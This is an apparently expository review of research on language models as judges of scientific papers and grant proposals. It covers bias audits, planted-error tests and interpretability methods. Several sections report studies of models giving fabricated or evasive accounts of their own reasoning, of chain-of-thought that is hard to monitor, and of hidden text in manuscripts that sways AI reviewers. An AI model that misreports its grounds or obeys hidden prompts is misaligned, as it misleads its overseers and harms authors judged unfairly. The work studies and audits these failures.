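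Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come to a more favourable conclusion by a different method. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and had them answer yes-or-no questions based on real data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

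gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its answer contains some information that an outsider could not supply.

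However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put the central considerations into words. They did not find that concealed bias, which that example seems to show, was the main problem. In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex, race or age. If they are right, a rationale may misstate how much a small sample affected the verdict even when no improper cue influenced it, and a test that plants cues would not detect this.

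For the newest closed models, outsiders depend largely on what the developers disclose. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but does not systematically report faithfulness tests.

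These tests and disclosures concern reasoning in general, so they don't establish how often a current model would omit an author's institution from its review of a paper. The evidence is not enough to assume either that newer models have solved the problem or that their acknowledgment rates are still near zero, as they were for 2024's models.

### Asking the model afterwards

A funder that receives a complaint might ask the model why it rejected the proposal. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how reliable such an answer is. They planted the cause of the model's output themselves, so they knew what it was.

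The researchers asked three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B, for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, before the answer, with a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme statements of hatred for humans.

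The insertions worked. The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. This is good evidence that reasoning text can influence an answer and isn't mere decoration. The researchers next asked each model why it had not mentioned the item, and sorted the replies into three classes:

- *Disclosure*: the reply gives the inserted reason as the model's own, for example that Einstein's name has pseudoscientific associations.
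- *Fabricated explanation*: the reply gives a specific but different cause, for example that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century.
- *Evasive response*: the reply gives no definite cause, for example that there are many great scientists to choose from.

With extreme reasons, disclosure rates were 5% for DeepSeek-R1, 18% for Qwen3 235B and 1% for Qwen3 8B. With plausible reasons, they rose to 35%, 71% and 14%, respectively. Three people who classified a sample of 500 replies agreed with the automatic grader on about 94% of them.

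The disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low. The paper appears to ask the follow-up question in every sample, including those where the model kept the item on its list and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of the plausible cases, so its disclosure rate among real omissions could be well over 50%. This problem hardly affects the extreme cases. In the paper's case studies, the instructions also told the model that users could not see its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to leave the reason out of its reply. The paper also tested requests for lists, which are very different from requests for reviews.

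For the flood-forecasting proposal, a reply that the applicants' college counted against them would be disclosure. A reply that blamed the single river basin for the whole gap in scores would be a fabricated explanation in this sense, although the criticism itself is fair. A reply that the round was very competitive, which rejected applicants also hear from people, would be evasive. The applicants could recognise the evasive reply, but they could not tell the other two apart. A funder that wants to know why a model reached a verdict would learn more by saving the original reasoning, if it has access to it, and rerunning the case with the college's name changed.

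### Is leaving out the cause the same as misreporting it?

Most of these tests treat a rationale as unfaithful if it omits the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. The computation behind an answer is spread across a whole network, so any readable account must leave most of it out. On this view, a rationale may correctly report some of what produced the answer without mentioning the cue.

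They support the objection with three kinds of experiment on multiple-choice questions, in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer. In one version a Stanford professor recommended the answer, in another the question's metadata contained it, and in a third black squares marked it. By the usual test, at least 80% of the reasoning in their main experiments was unfaithful because it didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer.

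First, they replaced that reasoning with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

Second, they sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. For the professor's recommendation, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 responses for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. For the metadata and the black squares, sampling more responses made little difference in these smaller models.

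Third, they separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. To measure the second effect, they took the reasoning a model had written with the hint present and attached it to the question without the hint. This usually made the hinted answer more probable.

Nobody expects a reviewer to list every influence, and a review that omits a cue may still be correct about everything it includes. This explains how Mayne and colleagues could find useful information in models' explanations while other researchers found important omissions.

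The experiments are less useful to someone who has only one review. If each rationale has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, but an author who receives one rationale still has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't mention it. The program that detected mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the cases it flagged were real mentions, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of their analysis on reasoning that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but that check did not cover the repeated sampling.

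The third experiment may even strengthen the worry about reviews. Suppose that the small college's name makes a model more likely to write that a single river basin is a serious limitation, and that this sentence then lowers the score. Deleting the sentence would change the score, so the rationale would count as faithful by that test. But the review would still omit the part of the explanation the applicants needed, which is that the same basin would have seemed a sensible scope with another name on the proposal.

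### Why a fluent review is weak evidence of analysis

An editor with no time to run such tests might rely on the quality of the review. If the review cites particular equations, explains why each fault matters and states what would change the recommendation, it seems reasonable to conclude that something analysed the paper.

In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well a review's text supports its verdict. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate 3,563 reviews of machine-learning papers on nine features, such as whether a review cites specific evidence and whether its claims could be refuted. The model also gave each review an overall score from 1 to 5 for reasoning quality. It saw only the reviews, not the papers, so it could not check whether any criticism was correct.

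On this scale, reviews from an AI reviewing system built at Stanford averaged 3.50, against 2.86 for human reviews. The AI reviews were also longer, and the difference fell from 0.65 to 0.17 after the researchers adjusted for length and venue. The AI reviews came from a public showcase, which may have favoured good examples, and they covered different papers from the human reviews. Scores on the nine features also mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that the rating model was responding to a general impression of analytical writing.

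Chen and colleagues call this the difference between a review's analytical form and its epistemic function, which is to find out what is wrong with a paper. Language models are very good at the form. A specific, well-organised criticism from a person has traditionally been some evidence of effort, because it was hard to write without reading the paper. A model can easily produce such prose whether or not its criticisms are sound.

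The text of a review does have some value as evidence. In a small follow-up, a model wrote two reviews for each of 35 papers, matched for length and for signs of specificity. One focused on a substantial fault and the other on peripheral requests. The rating model preferred the first in 33 of the 35 pairs. This shows that a review's text can indicate whether it is aimed at an important question. However, models from the same family wrote and rated the reviews, and nobody established that the substantial faults were real, which would require reading the papers.

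### If the criticisms are true, does the cause matter?

One objection to this inquiry is that once a person has opened the paper and confirmed the criticisms, what caused the model to make them may not seem to matter. A gap in a proof is still a gap, whether the reviewer found it through careful reading or out of spite. Scientists normally judge arguments by their merits and ignore the motives of the people who make them, and a criticism that anyone can check is worth more than a critic's sincere account of what led to it.

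This objection is correct for some purposes. When only a paper's authors see a model's comments, there is no verdict to explain. The objection also holds for faults that would get any paper rejected. If the venue rejects every paper whose central theorem is false, and this paper's is false, that fault is enough to explain the rejection. An improper cue may have made the model look harder for the fault, which would be unfair to authors whose papers got more scrutiny than others, but it would not make this rejection wrong.

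Most criticisms are of common faults, such as a sample that could be larger, a missing comparison or a claim that goes a little too far. Almost every paper has at least one, so reviewers have to decide how much each fault counts, and venues and funders have to choose among flawed submissions. A list of criticisms, even if they are all true, doesn't explain why one paper was rejected for its faults when another with similar faults was accepted.

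Suppose that a funder receives 40 proposals of similar quality, 20 from small colleges and 20 from famous universities, and that each relies on a single study site. A model judge rejects 16 from the small colleges and 8 from the famous universities, and all 24 rejection letters criticise the single site. Each applicant could check the letter against the proposal and find the criticism true, and a panel member who checked all 24 would find no mistake either. Someone could discover that the institution had affected the outcome only by looking at the proposals that passed with the same fault, or by swapping the names and running the model again.

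## What can tests from outside show about a model's grounds?

Anyone who can send text to a model and read its scores can swap the names on a proposal and run the model again, without access to its weights or hidden states. Some researchers who audit model judges from outside change only the author's details. Others plant errors in papers or look for patterns in the scores of thousands of submissions. The strength of the evidence depends a lot on whether the researchers changed something themselves or only compared papers that already differed.

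### Changing only the author

When a judge gives scores, auditors can measure how far a cue moves them on average. They give the judge n proposals twice, once with a famous university's name and once with a small college's, and subtract:

d = score with the university − score with the college

They then average d over all the proposals. A gap that is too large to be chance must come from the name, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precisely they have measured it:

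average of d ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from proposal to proposal.

Suppose a funder tests 100 proposals on a six-point scale and finds an average difference of 0.30 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The margin is 1.96 × 1.2 ÷ 10, or about 0.24, so the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54, and the university's name probably raises scores a little. If the funder had tested only 25 proposals and found the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.77, and the funder could not rule out that the name had no effect. A funder could therefore get a finding of "no significant bias" by running a small enough test.

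Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested one model, GPT-4o-mini. They took ten recent papers from PNAS, a multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to 40 invented authors at each of four universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model acted as an editor in some requests and a reviewer in others, and gave five judgements, including quality scores from 1 to 100 and recommendations to reject. The researchers repeated every combination 50 times and added versions with no author, for a total of 402,500 responses.

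Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered a paper's quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields tested and was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%. It remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because 40 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of producing at least one.

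The evidence on rejections is weaker. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2% for the less prestigious universities, with a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) Howell and colleagues call the effects on rejection mostly fragile. One effect that survived correction was that women's disadvantage relative to men was 1.6 percentage points greater at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. They also report that naming any author reduced rejections by 1.7 points compared with a blind version. But there were only 500 blind responses for each judgement, so the difference amounts to fewer than ten recommendations.

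A 1% penalty takes less than one point from a paper that would otherwise score 85 out of 100. That would matter only to a paper close to the threshold, and these ten had all been good enough for PNAS. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist and perhaps grow for weaker submissions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, came to the opposite conclusion, that author identity influenced neither of the two models tested. Alharbi gave 165 ICLR submissions to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both models with public weights, and attributed the submissions to highly ranked institutions, to invented institutions with modest names, or to nobody. Qwen gave an average score of 7.44 with the prestigious institutions and 7.38 with the modest ones, and Pixtral gave 7.13 and 7.08.

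However, those gaps are about 0.8% and 0.7% of the scores, roughly the size of the penalty that Howell and colleagues found. The two studies may disagree less about the models than about whether a difference this small can be distinguished from chance. Howell and colleagues had many more responses, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

The judges in Alharbi's test gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of papers, including clear rejects that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. A judge that gives nearly every paper a 7 will pass almost any test for favouritism, but only because its scores hardly respond to anything.

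Substitution can only detect the influence of what the auditor swaps. Names and addresses are easy to swap, but removing an expensive telescope from a proposal makes it a different proposal. If a journal only deletes the author's name, the model may still identify the author. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, so Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

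### Planting a known error

A judge should ignore the author's address but respond to a serious mistake. To test whether it does respond, researchers insert an error into a paper and check whether the judge reports it. If a review praises the paper's statistics but misses an invalid test the researchers inserted, the praise can't rest on a competent check of the statistics.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles under a blinded protocol. The articles were all published in 2026, in 20 science and medical journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%), with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each manuscript. Individual models detected between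 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

Hamroun reads the harsh verdicts as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models often objected to sound work. On this reading, most of the articles should have passed because they had already survived editorial review. That is debatable, because journals do publish flawed papers, and reviewers often demand major revisions even to papers that turn out well. The range between models, from 17.5% to 100%, is harder to dismiss, because all four reviewed the same articles and the difference must therefore come from the models. A recommendation from the model that objected to all 200 articles is as uninformative as one from the models in Verma's study that accepted nearly every paper.

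The detection rates are easier to interpret, but they depend on which errors the researchers plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%. But GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors and only 22% of the citation errors, so its overall rate would have been much lower if the test had included more citation errors. Most systems also found blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

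Missing information seems to be especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the pooled figure may overstate how well the systems would work together in practice. A system that objected to every sentence would catch every inserted mistake, and pooling the systems' criticisms also pools their false alarms.

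The instructions also affect how many errors a model detects. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the ICLR submissions, most of them contradictions between one part of a paper and another. The two models detected 12.1% of them under the ordinary instructions and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as text claiming that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews that the models wrote without access to the figures described those figures anyway. These models are well behind the current ones, but the last result is a useful warning, because an author who reads a comment on a figure will naturally assume that the reviewer had the figure.

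People miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

A detection rate also does not quite measure what changed the verdict. A judge may describe a flaw at length but give the paper the same score it would have given without the flaw, or it may lower the score because of the flaw and not mention it. To find out whether the flaw affected the score, an auditor has to have the judge score the paper several times with the flaw and several times without it, then compare the averages. The calculation is the same as for substitution, but here the auditor hopes to find a difference.

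The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects more broadly. He agrees that models are good at spotting errors, but says that a test with errors injected into clinical trials has little in common with typical review in the life sciences, where much of the argument is about whether the evidence is strong enough and the question interesting enough. Nobody can plant a known error in a paper's significance, so planted errors can test only the part of a verdict that concerns correctness, and a correct paper can still be rejected for other reasons.

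### Patterns across thousands of papers

Auditors who don't know what to swap or plant can look for features that tend to accompany high scores. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, did this with 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 and four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. For each paper, they subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating, then checked which kinds of papers had larger gaps.

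The clearest pattern involved title length. On a scale from 1 to 10, the gap between model and human ratings was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest, after adjusting for other features of the papers and their authors. Papers with many formulas had gaps 0.10 to 0.29 points lower than papers with few. Both patterns appeared for all four models.

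It would be a mistake to conclude that an author can gain most of a point by lengthening a title. The outcome here is a difference between two ratings, and either could be responsible for the pattern. Consider an invented judge that gives every paper a 7:

| | Model's rating | Average human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with long titles | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Papers with short titles | 7.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

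The gap is 0.8 points larger for long titles, but the title had no effect on this judge. Long titles were only correlated with lower human ratings, perhaps because certain kinds of projects tend to have both long titles and critical reviewers.

The real models' ratings showed a weaker form of this indifference. For the papers that people liked least, all four models gave ratings 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than people had. Qin and colleagues tried to correct for this by training a separate program to predict human ratings from a paper's text and adjusting for its predictions. The program accounted for about 37% of the variation in human ratings, so differences in quality that it missed could still contribute to the result. They therefore describe their findings as associations, and suggest controlled changes to manuscripts as a next step.

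The number of formulas raises a similar problem. The models may undervalue mathematics, human reviewers may overvalue it, or the software that converted the PDFs to text may have garbled some of the equations, so that the models judged worse versions of the papers than the human reviewers read. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Testing the first would require changing the mathematics in a paper without changing anything else of value, which is much harder than changing a title.

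Another part of the study does support a causal conclusion, because the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the same papers under ten different sets of instructions. With the review form, the reviewer guidelines and some advice on conduct, its ratings averaged 1.40 points above the human ones. When the researchers added guidance for area chairs on being selective, including advice to choose the lower rating when undecided, the gap fell to 0.20 points.

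The correlation between the model's ranking of the papers and the human ranking barely changed, from 0.399 to 0.387. The added guidance made the model stricter but no better at telling which papers people preferred. Another set of instructions included past score patterns and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. This reduced the average gap to 0.05 points, but the correlation was only 0.321.

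A few paragraphs of instructions that the venue might not have included thus changed an average paper's score by 1.2 points. This may do little harm if every paper is judged under the same instructions and the venue accepts a fixed number. If the venue instead rejects everything below a fixed score, the wording of the instructions could decide the outcome for a large share of the papers.

### Do models favour machine-written papers?

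Models might also prefer text that resembles their own. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a paper or review as machine-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

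Machine-assisted reviews at ICLR at first seemed to favour machine-assisted papers. They scored those papers about 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers about 0.25 points higher, a difference of about 0.38 points. The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, using only papers that had received both kinds of review. Finally, they split those papers into bands according to a human rating they had set aside for the purpose.

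| Comparison | Extra leniency towards machine-assisted papers (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, adjusted for subject area | 0.376 | below 0.001 |
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Same paper, rated 3 or lower | 0.038 | 0.332 |
| Same paper, rated 5 | 0.082 | 0.292 |
| Same paper, rated 6 | −0.090 | 0.524 |
| Same paper, rated 8 or higher | 0.369 | 0.137 |

About three-quarters of the apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, and none of the four bands showed a significant effect. They explain that most of the original result arose because machine-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and machine-assisted papers were more often weak. Machine-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest band and 2.2% of the highest.

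This account of the main pattern seems right to me, but the evidence does not rule out a smaller preference. The highest band contained only 29 machine-assisted papers, so its large estimate could be real or due to chance. A separate regression, which compared different papers within each band, still showed significant favouritism for papers of middling quality.

The reviewers who used models to help with those reviews could have changed or ignored the models' suggestions. To see what a model would do alone, the researchers had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. In a sample of all ICLR submissions, its scores exceeded those of human reviewers by 0.625 points more for machine-assisted papers than for others, but there was no such difference among accepted papers. A judge that gives nearly constant scores will look most generous where people give the lowest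 ratings, as in the invented example about titles.

The labels in the study are also uncertain. The method relied on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may have missed text from other models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites evidence that detectors also frequently wrongly flag reviews that a person wrote and a model only polished. A more direct test would have a model rewrite a paper's prose without changing its content, and compare the scores of the two versions. Even then, a higher score might reflect clearer writing, which a reviewer is entitled to reward.

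### Text that only the model receives

A manuscript file can contain text that a model receives but human readers don't see. Some authors have used such text to try to influence reviews. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested the effect on GPT-5-mini with papers from two machine-learning conferences. Some hidden text made little difference, but other text substantially changed the ratings and the weaknesses the model listed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several reviewing systems and found that hidden text strongly influenced the reviews from all of them, although some systems' scores moved only mildly on one of the study's two measures.

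These experiments are also substitution tests, with two versions of a paper that look identical to a person. If the scores differ by more than chance, the quality of the research can't explain the difference. This doesn't show that hidden text affects many real verdicts, which would depend on how many authors use it and how well a venue checks for it. But a venue can't support a claim that its verdicts rest on the merits of the papers unless it knows that the model received the same text a person would read. It can check this by saving the model's input and comparing it with the visible pages.

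In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts. A ban gives venues a basis for punishing authors they catch, but hidden prompts may affect other authors most. When papers compete for limited places, one that rises through manipulation can displace another that would have been accepted. The displaced paper's author would find nothing wrong in their own manuscript or review.

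### From an average effect to a single rejection

Suppose the applicants with the flood-forecasting proposal learn that the funder's audit found an average penalty of 0.30 points for small colleges. Every small college's proposal could be losing 0.30 points, or 15 out of 100 could be losing two points and the rest nothing. If the proposal missed the threshold by a full point, the penalty made no difference in the first case but may have decided the outcome in the second. The applicants can't tell from the average which case they are in.

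The audit might not apply to the model that judged them. Howell and colleagues collected responses from one version of GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and February 2025, but their revised paper is from August 2026. Researchers outside a funder also usually have to write their own instructions, because they don't have the funder's. The instructions changed DeepSeek's ratings so much that an audit of the same model under different instructions is only a rough guide to how the funder's model behaves.

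These audits can also only detect the influence of factors that somebody thought to test. A model could pass tests for institution, gender and title length and still respond to the applicants' choice of river, if nobody had a reason to test the same application with a different river. Testing hundreds of features would help, but it would also produce more false positives, and correcting for them makes small real effects harder to detect.

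The applicants would learn more from swapping the name on their own proposal and rerunning the same model version with the same instructions than from any average. But if the swap made no difference, they would have ruled out only the name and still wouldn't know why the proposal got a 2.

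## What can be seen inside a model that is judging?

Besides swapping names and comparing scores, a funder that runs a model with public weights can record the model's hidden states as it reads the flood-forecasting proposal and produces the score of 2. The funder can also alter those states during the run to see whether the score changes. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, developed these methods mostly for other purposes, but in 2026 several groups used them on model judges.

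### Probes, steering and ablation

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states. The usual kind multiplies each entry of a hidden state h by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To build a probe for institutions, a researcher would record the model's hidden states for a few hundred proposals, label each proposal as coming from a small college or a famous university, find the weights that best separate the two groups, and test the probe on proposals left out of the fitting. If the probe classifies those proposals accurately, the hidden states contain information about the institution. This would be expected, since the institution's name is on the first page. It wouldn't show that the institution affects the score, because hidden states can contain information that doesn't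 affect the model's output.

*Steering* tests for an effect. The researcher chooses a direction v in the space of hidden states, adds a multiple of it at one layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how far to move h along v, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. If h is (3.0, 1.0) and v is (0.6, −0.8), then α = 2 gives (4.2, −0.6). If the score changes, that direction can affect the score. But this doesn't show that the direction affected the original score, because the researcher may have put the model into a state that it would never reach by reading a proposal.

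*Ablation* and *patching* test the parts of the model. In ablation, the researcher sets a part's output to zero, or removes one direction from it, and checks what the model can no longer do. Removing parts can also damage a model in general, so a careful study compares the result with what happens when randomly chosen parts are removed. In patching, the researcher replaces a part's output with its output from another run. If copying one part's output from the famous-university version of the proposal into the small-college version moved the score most of the way from 2 to 5, then much of the name's effect could pass through that part. By repeating this across the model, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections that accounts for most of some behaviour.

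Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that someone can decode information from a judge's hidden states, that changing those states can change the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They say their experiments establish the first two but not the third, which is the one the rejected applicants care about.

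### A direction for unfair scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the applicants' problem. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, many of them in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with answers written by six language models. They then made versions of each answer that differed only in framing. Of the seven kinds of framing, one put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer, and another added a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful.

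Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable framing lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, while favourable framing had a much smaller effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the GPT-2 label lowered an answer's score by 0.38 points on average, and the note about unhappy reviewers lowered it by 1.56. The second figure may be relevant to a venue that shows its model the earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper.

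The researchers looked inside three of the judges, all with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Run the judge on the plain answer and on the reframed one, and record the hidden state at the last token of the input at every layer.
2. Keep the pairs in which the framing moved the score substantially (the threshold was two points), and subtract one hidden state from the other: Δh = h(reframed) − h(plain).
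3. Combine the differences for each kind of framing into a single direction v. They tried six methods, including a type of median and the boundary that best separates the two groups of hidden states.
4. Add v at one layer while the judge scores plain answers, and subtract it while the judge scores reframed ones.

Adding the direction to plain answers reproduced the biased scores without changing the text. Subtracting it from reframed answers brought their scores back close to the originals. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores, so the judge still worked under steering. As a control, random directions of the same length shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much.

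That control rules out the possibility that any large push would have the same effect. But the researchers computed v from pairs whose scores had changed a lot, so the direction might represent something like "give a lower score" rather than "this comes from a poor source". In a second control, they steered with the direction for a different kind of framing. The shift was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the right direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. So each direction seems to be partly specific to its cue and partly shared with the others. If a funder found that the flood-forecasting proposal lay far along a "low prestige" direction, some of that might reflect the low score itself, whatever its cause.

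Xu and colleagues claim that steering shows the direction is sufficient to control the scores. They do not claim that it is the only or natural route by which framing affects the scores, and they say that tracing the route would take other methods, such as patching individual paths through the model.

The directions also helped to predict which answers would lose at least one point. The researchers measured how far each hidden state lay along them and fitted a simple classifier to those measurements. On three benchmarks not used in the fitting, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is here the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen answer that lost a point than to a randomly chosen answer that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives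 1.

This is good enough to help a funder decide what to check, but not to settle any individual case. A funder using a classifier with an AUC of about 0.82 could typically catch 75% of the affected verdicts if it accepted false alarms on 25% of the others. If the cue had affected 100 of 1,000 verdicts, the funder would flag 75 of those and 225 unaffected ones, so only a quarter of the flags would be right. The benchmarks were new to the classifier, but the seven kinds of framing were not, so the result is no evidence that it would detect a cue that nobody had thought of.

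### Where the score takes shape

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to trace how a judge normally gets from a text to a score, which steering along a direction doesn't reveal. They studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, starting from an inconsistency in how one of them judged similarity. Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether they were similar.

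The researchers used five tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how many stars a Yelp review implies, and which of two chatbot answers is better. For each task they made pairs of prompts of equal length, one that should get a high rating and one that should get a low rating. They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in rating by multiplying the change in the sending part's output between the two prompts by how sensitive the rating is to that output. To check the estimates, they ran the model on one prompt, set the most important connections to their values from the other, and measured how much of the gap in the average rating this closed.

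In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly the whole gap, while restoring randomly chosen connections recovered almost none. The circuits for different tasks also overlapped a good deal. On Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half their parts or more.

Feldhus and colleagues then traced one circuit for the rating version of each task and another for the yes-or-no version. They call the overlap the "Latent Evaluator" and the parts that belong to only one version "Task Formatters". For example, of the 17 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) they analysed in Gemma 3 12B's grammaticality circuits, 3 served both versions, 9 only the rating and 5 only the yes-or-no answer.

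If the shared part is for judging, removing it should ruin the model's ratings but leave its general knowledge mostly intact. The ratings did collapse. The table shows the effect on one of the knowledge tests, a set of multiple-choice questions on clinical medicine, alongside the average effect of removing the same number of parts at random.

| Model | Intact | Shared evaluator removed | Random parts removed |
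|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Gemma 3 27B is the clearest case, since removing its evaluator took away its ability to rate but none of its clinical knowledge. The two smallest models lost about 30 points, a large drop, though random removal was worse. Gemma 3 12B is the exception, since removing its evaluator did far more damage than random removal. Removing only the three shared attention heads lowered its score on each of three knowledge tests by 14 to 18 points. It was also the model whose circuits failed to recover the gap on chatbot answers and Yelp reviews. Removing the evaluator made both Gemma models worse at completing plain factual statements, but not the Qwen and Llama models.

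Judging and knowing would naturally be somewhat entangled in peer review, because whether a sample is too small depends on what is usual in the field. Judging grammar depends less on such knowledge, so a circuit found on short sentences may look tidier than one for judging papers would.

The last experiment tested the explanation for the inconsistency. The researchers recorded the evaluator's activity while a model was giving a text five stars, then inserted that activity while the same model was answering a yes-or-no question that it would otherwise have answered "No". If the evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should flip to "Yes". In Qwen2.5 7B, it flipped at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. Across all the models, however, the flip rate was above 90% in only 6 of the 24 combinations tested and below 10% in 11, although some of these had few pairs.

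Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgement is stable and that the formatting parts often fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that in some models the evaluator's activity may instead be specific to one format, but think their steering experiments favour the first explanation. I find their conclusion convincing for Qwen2.5 7B and less so for the other models.

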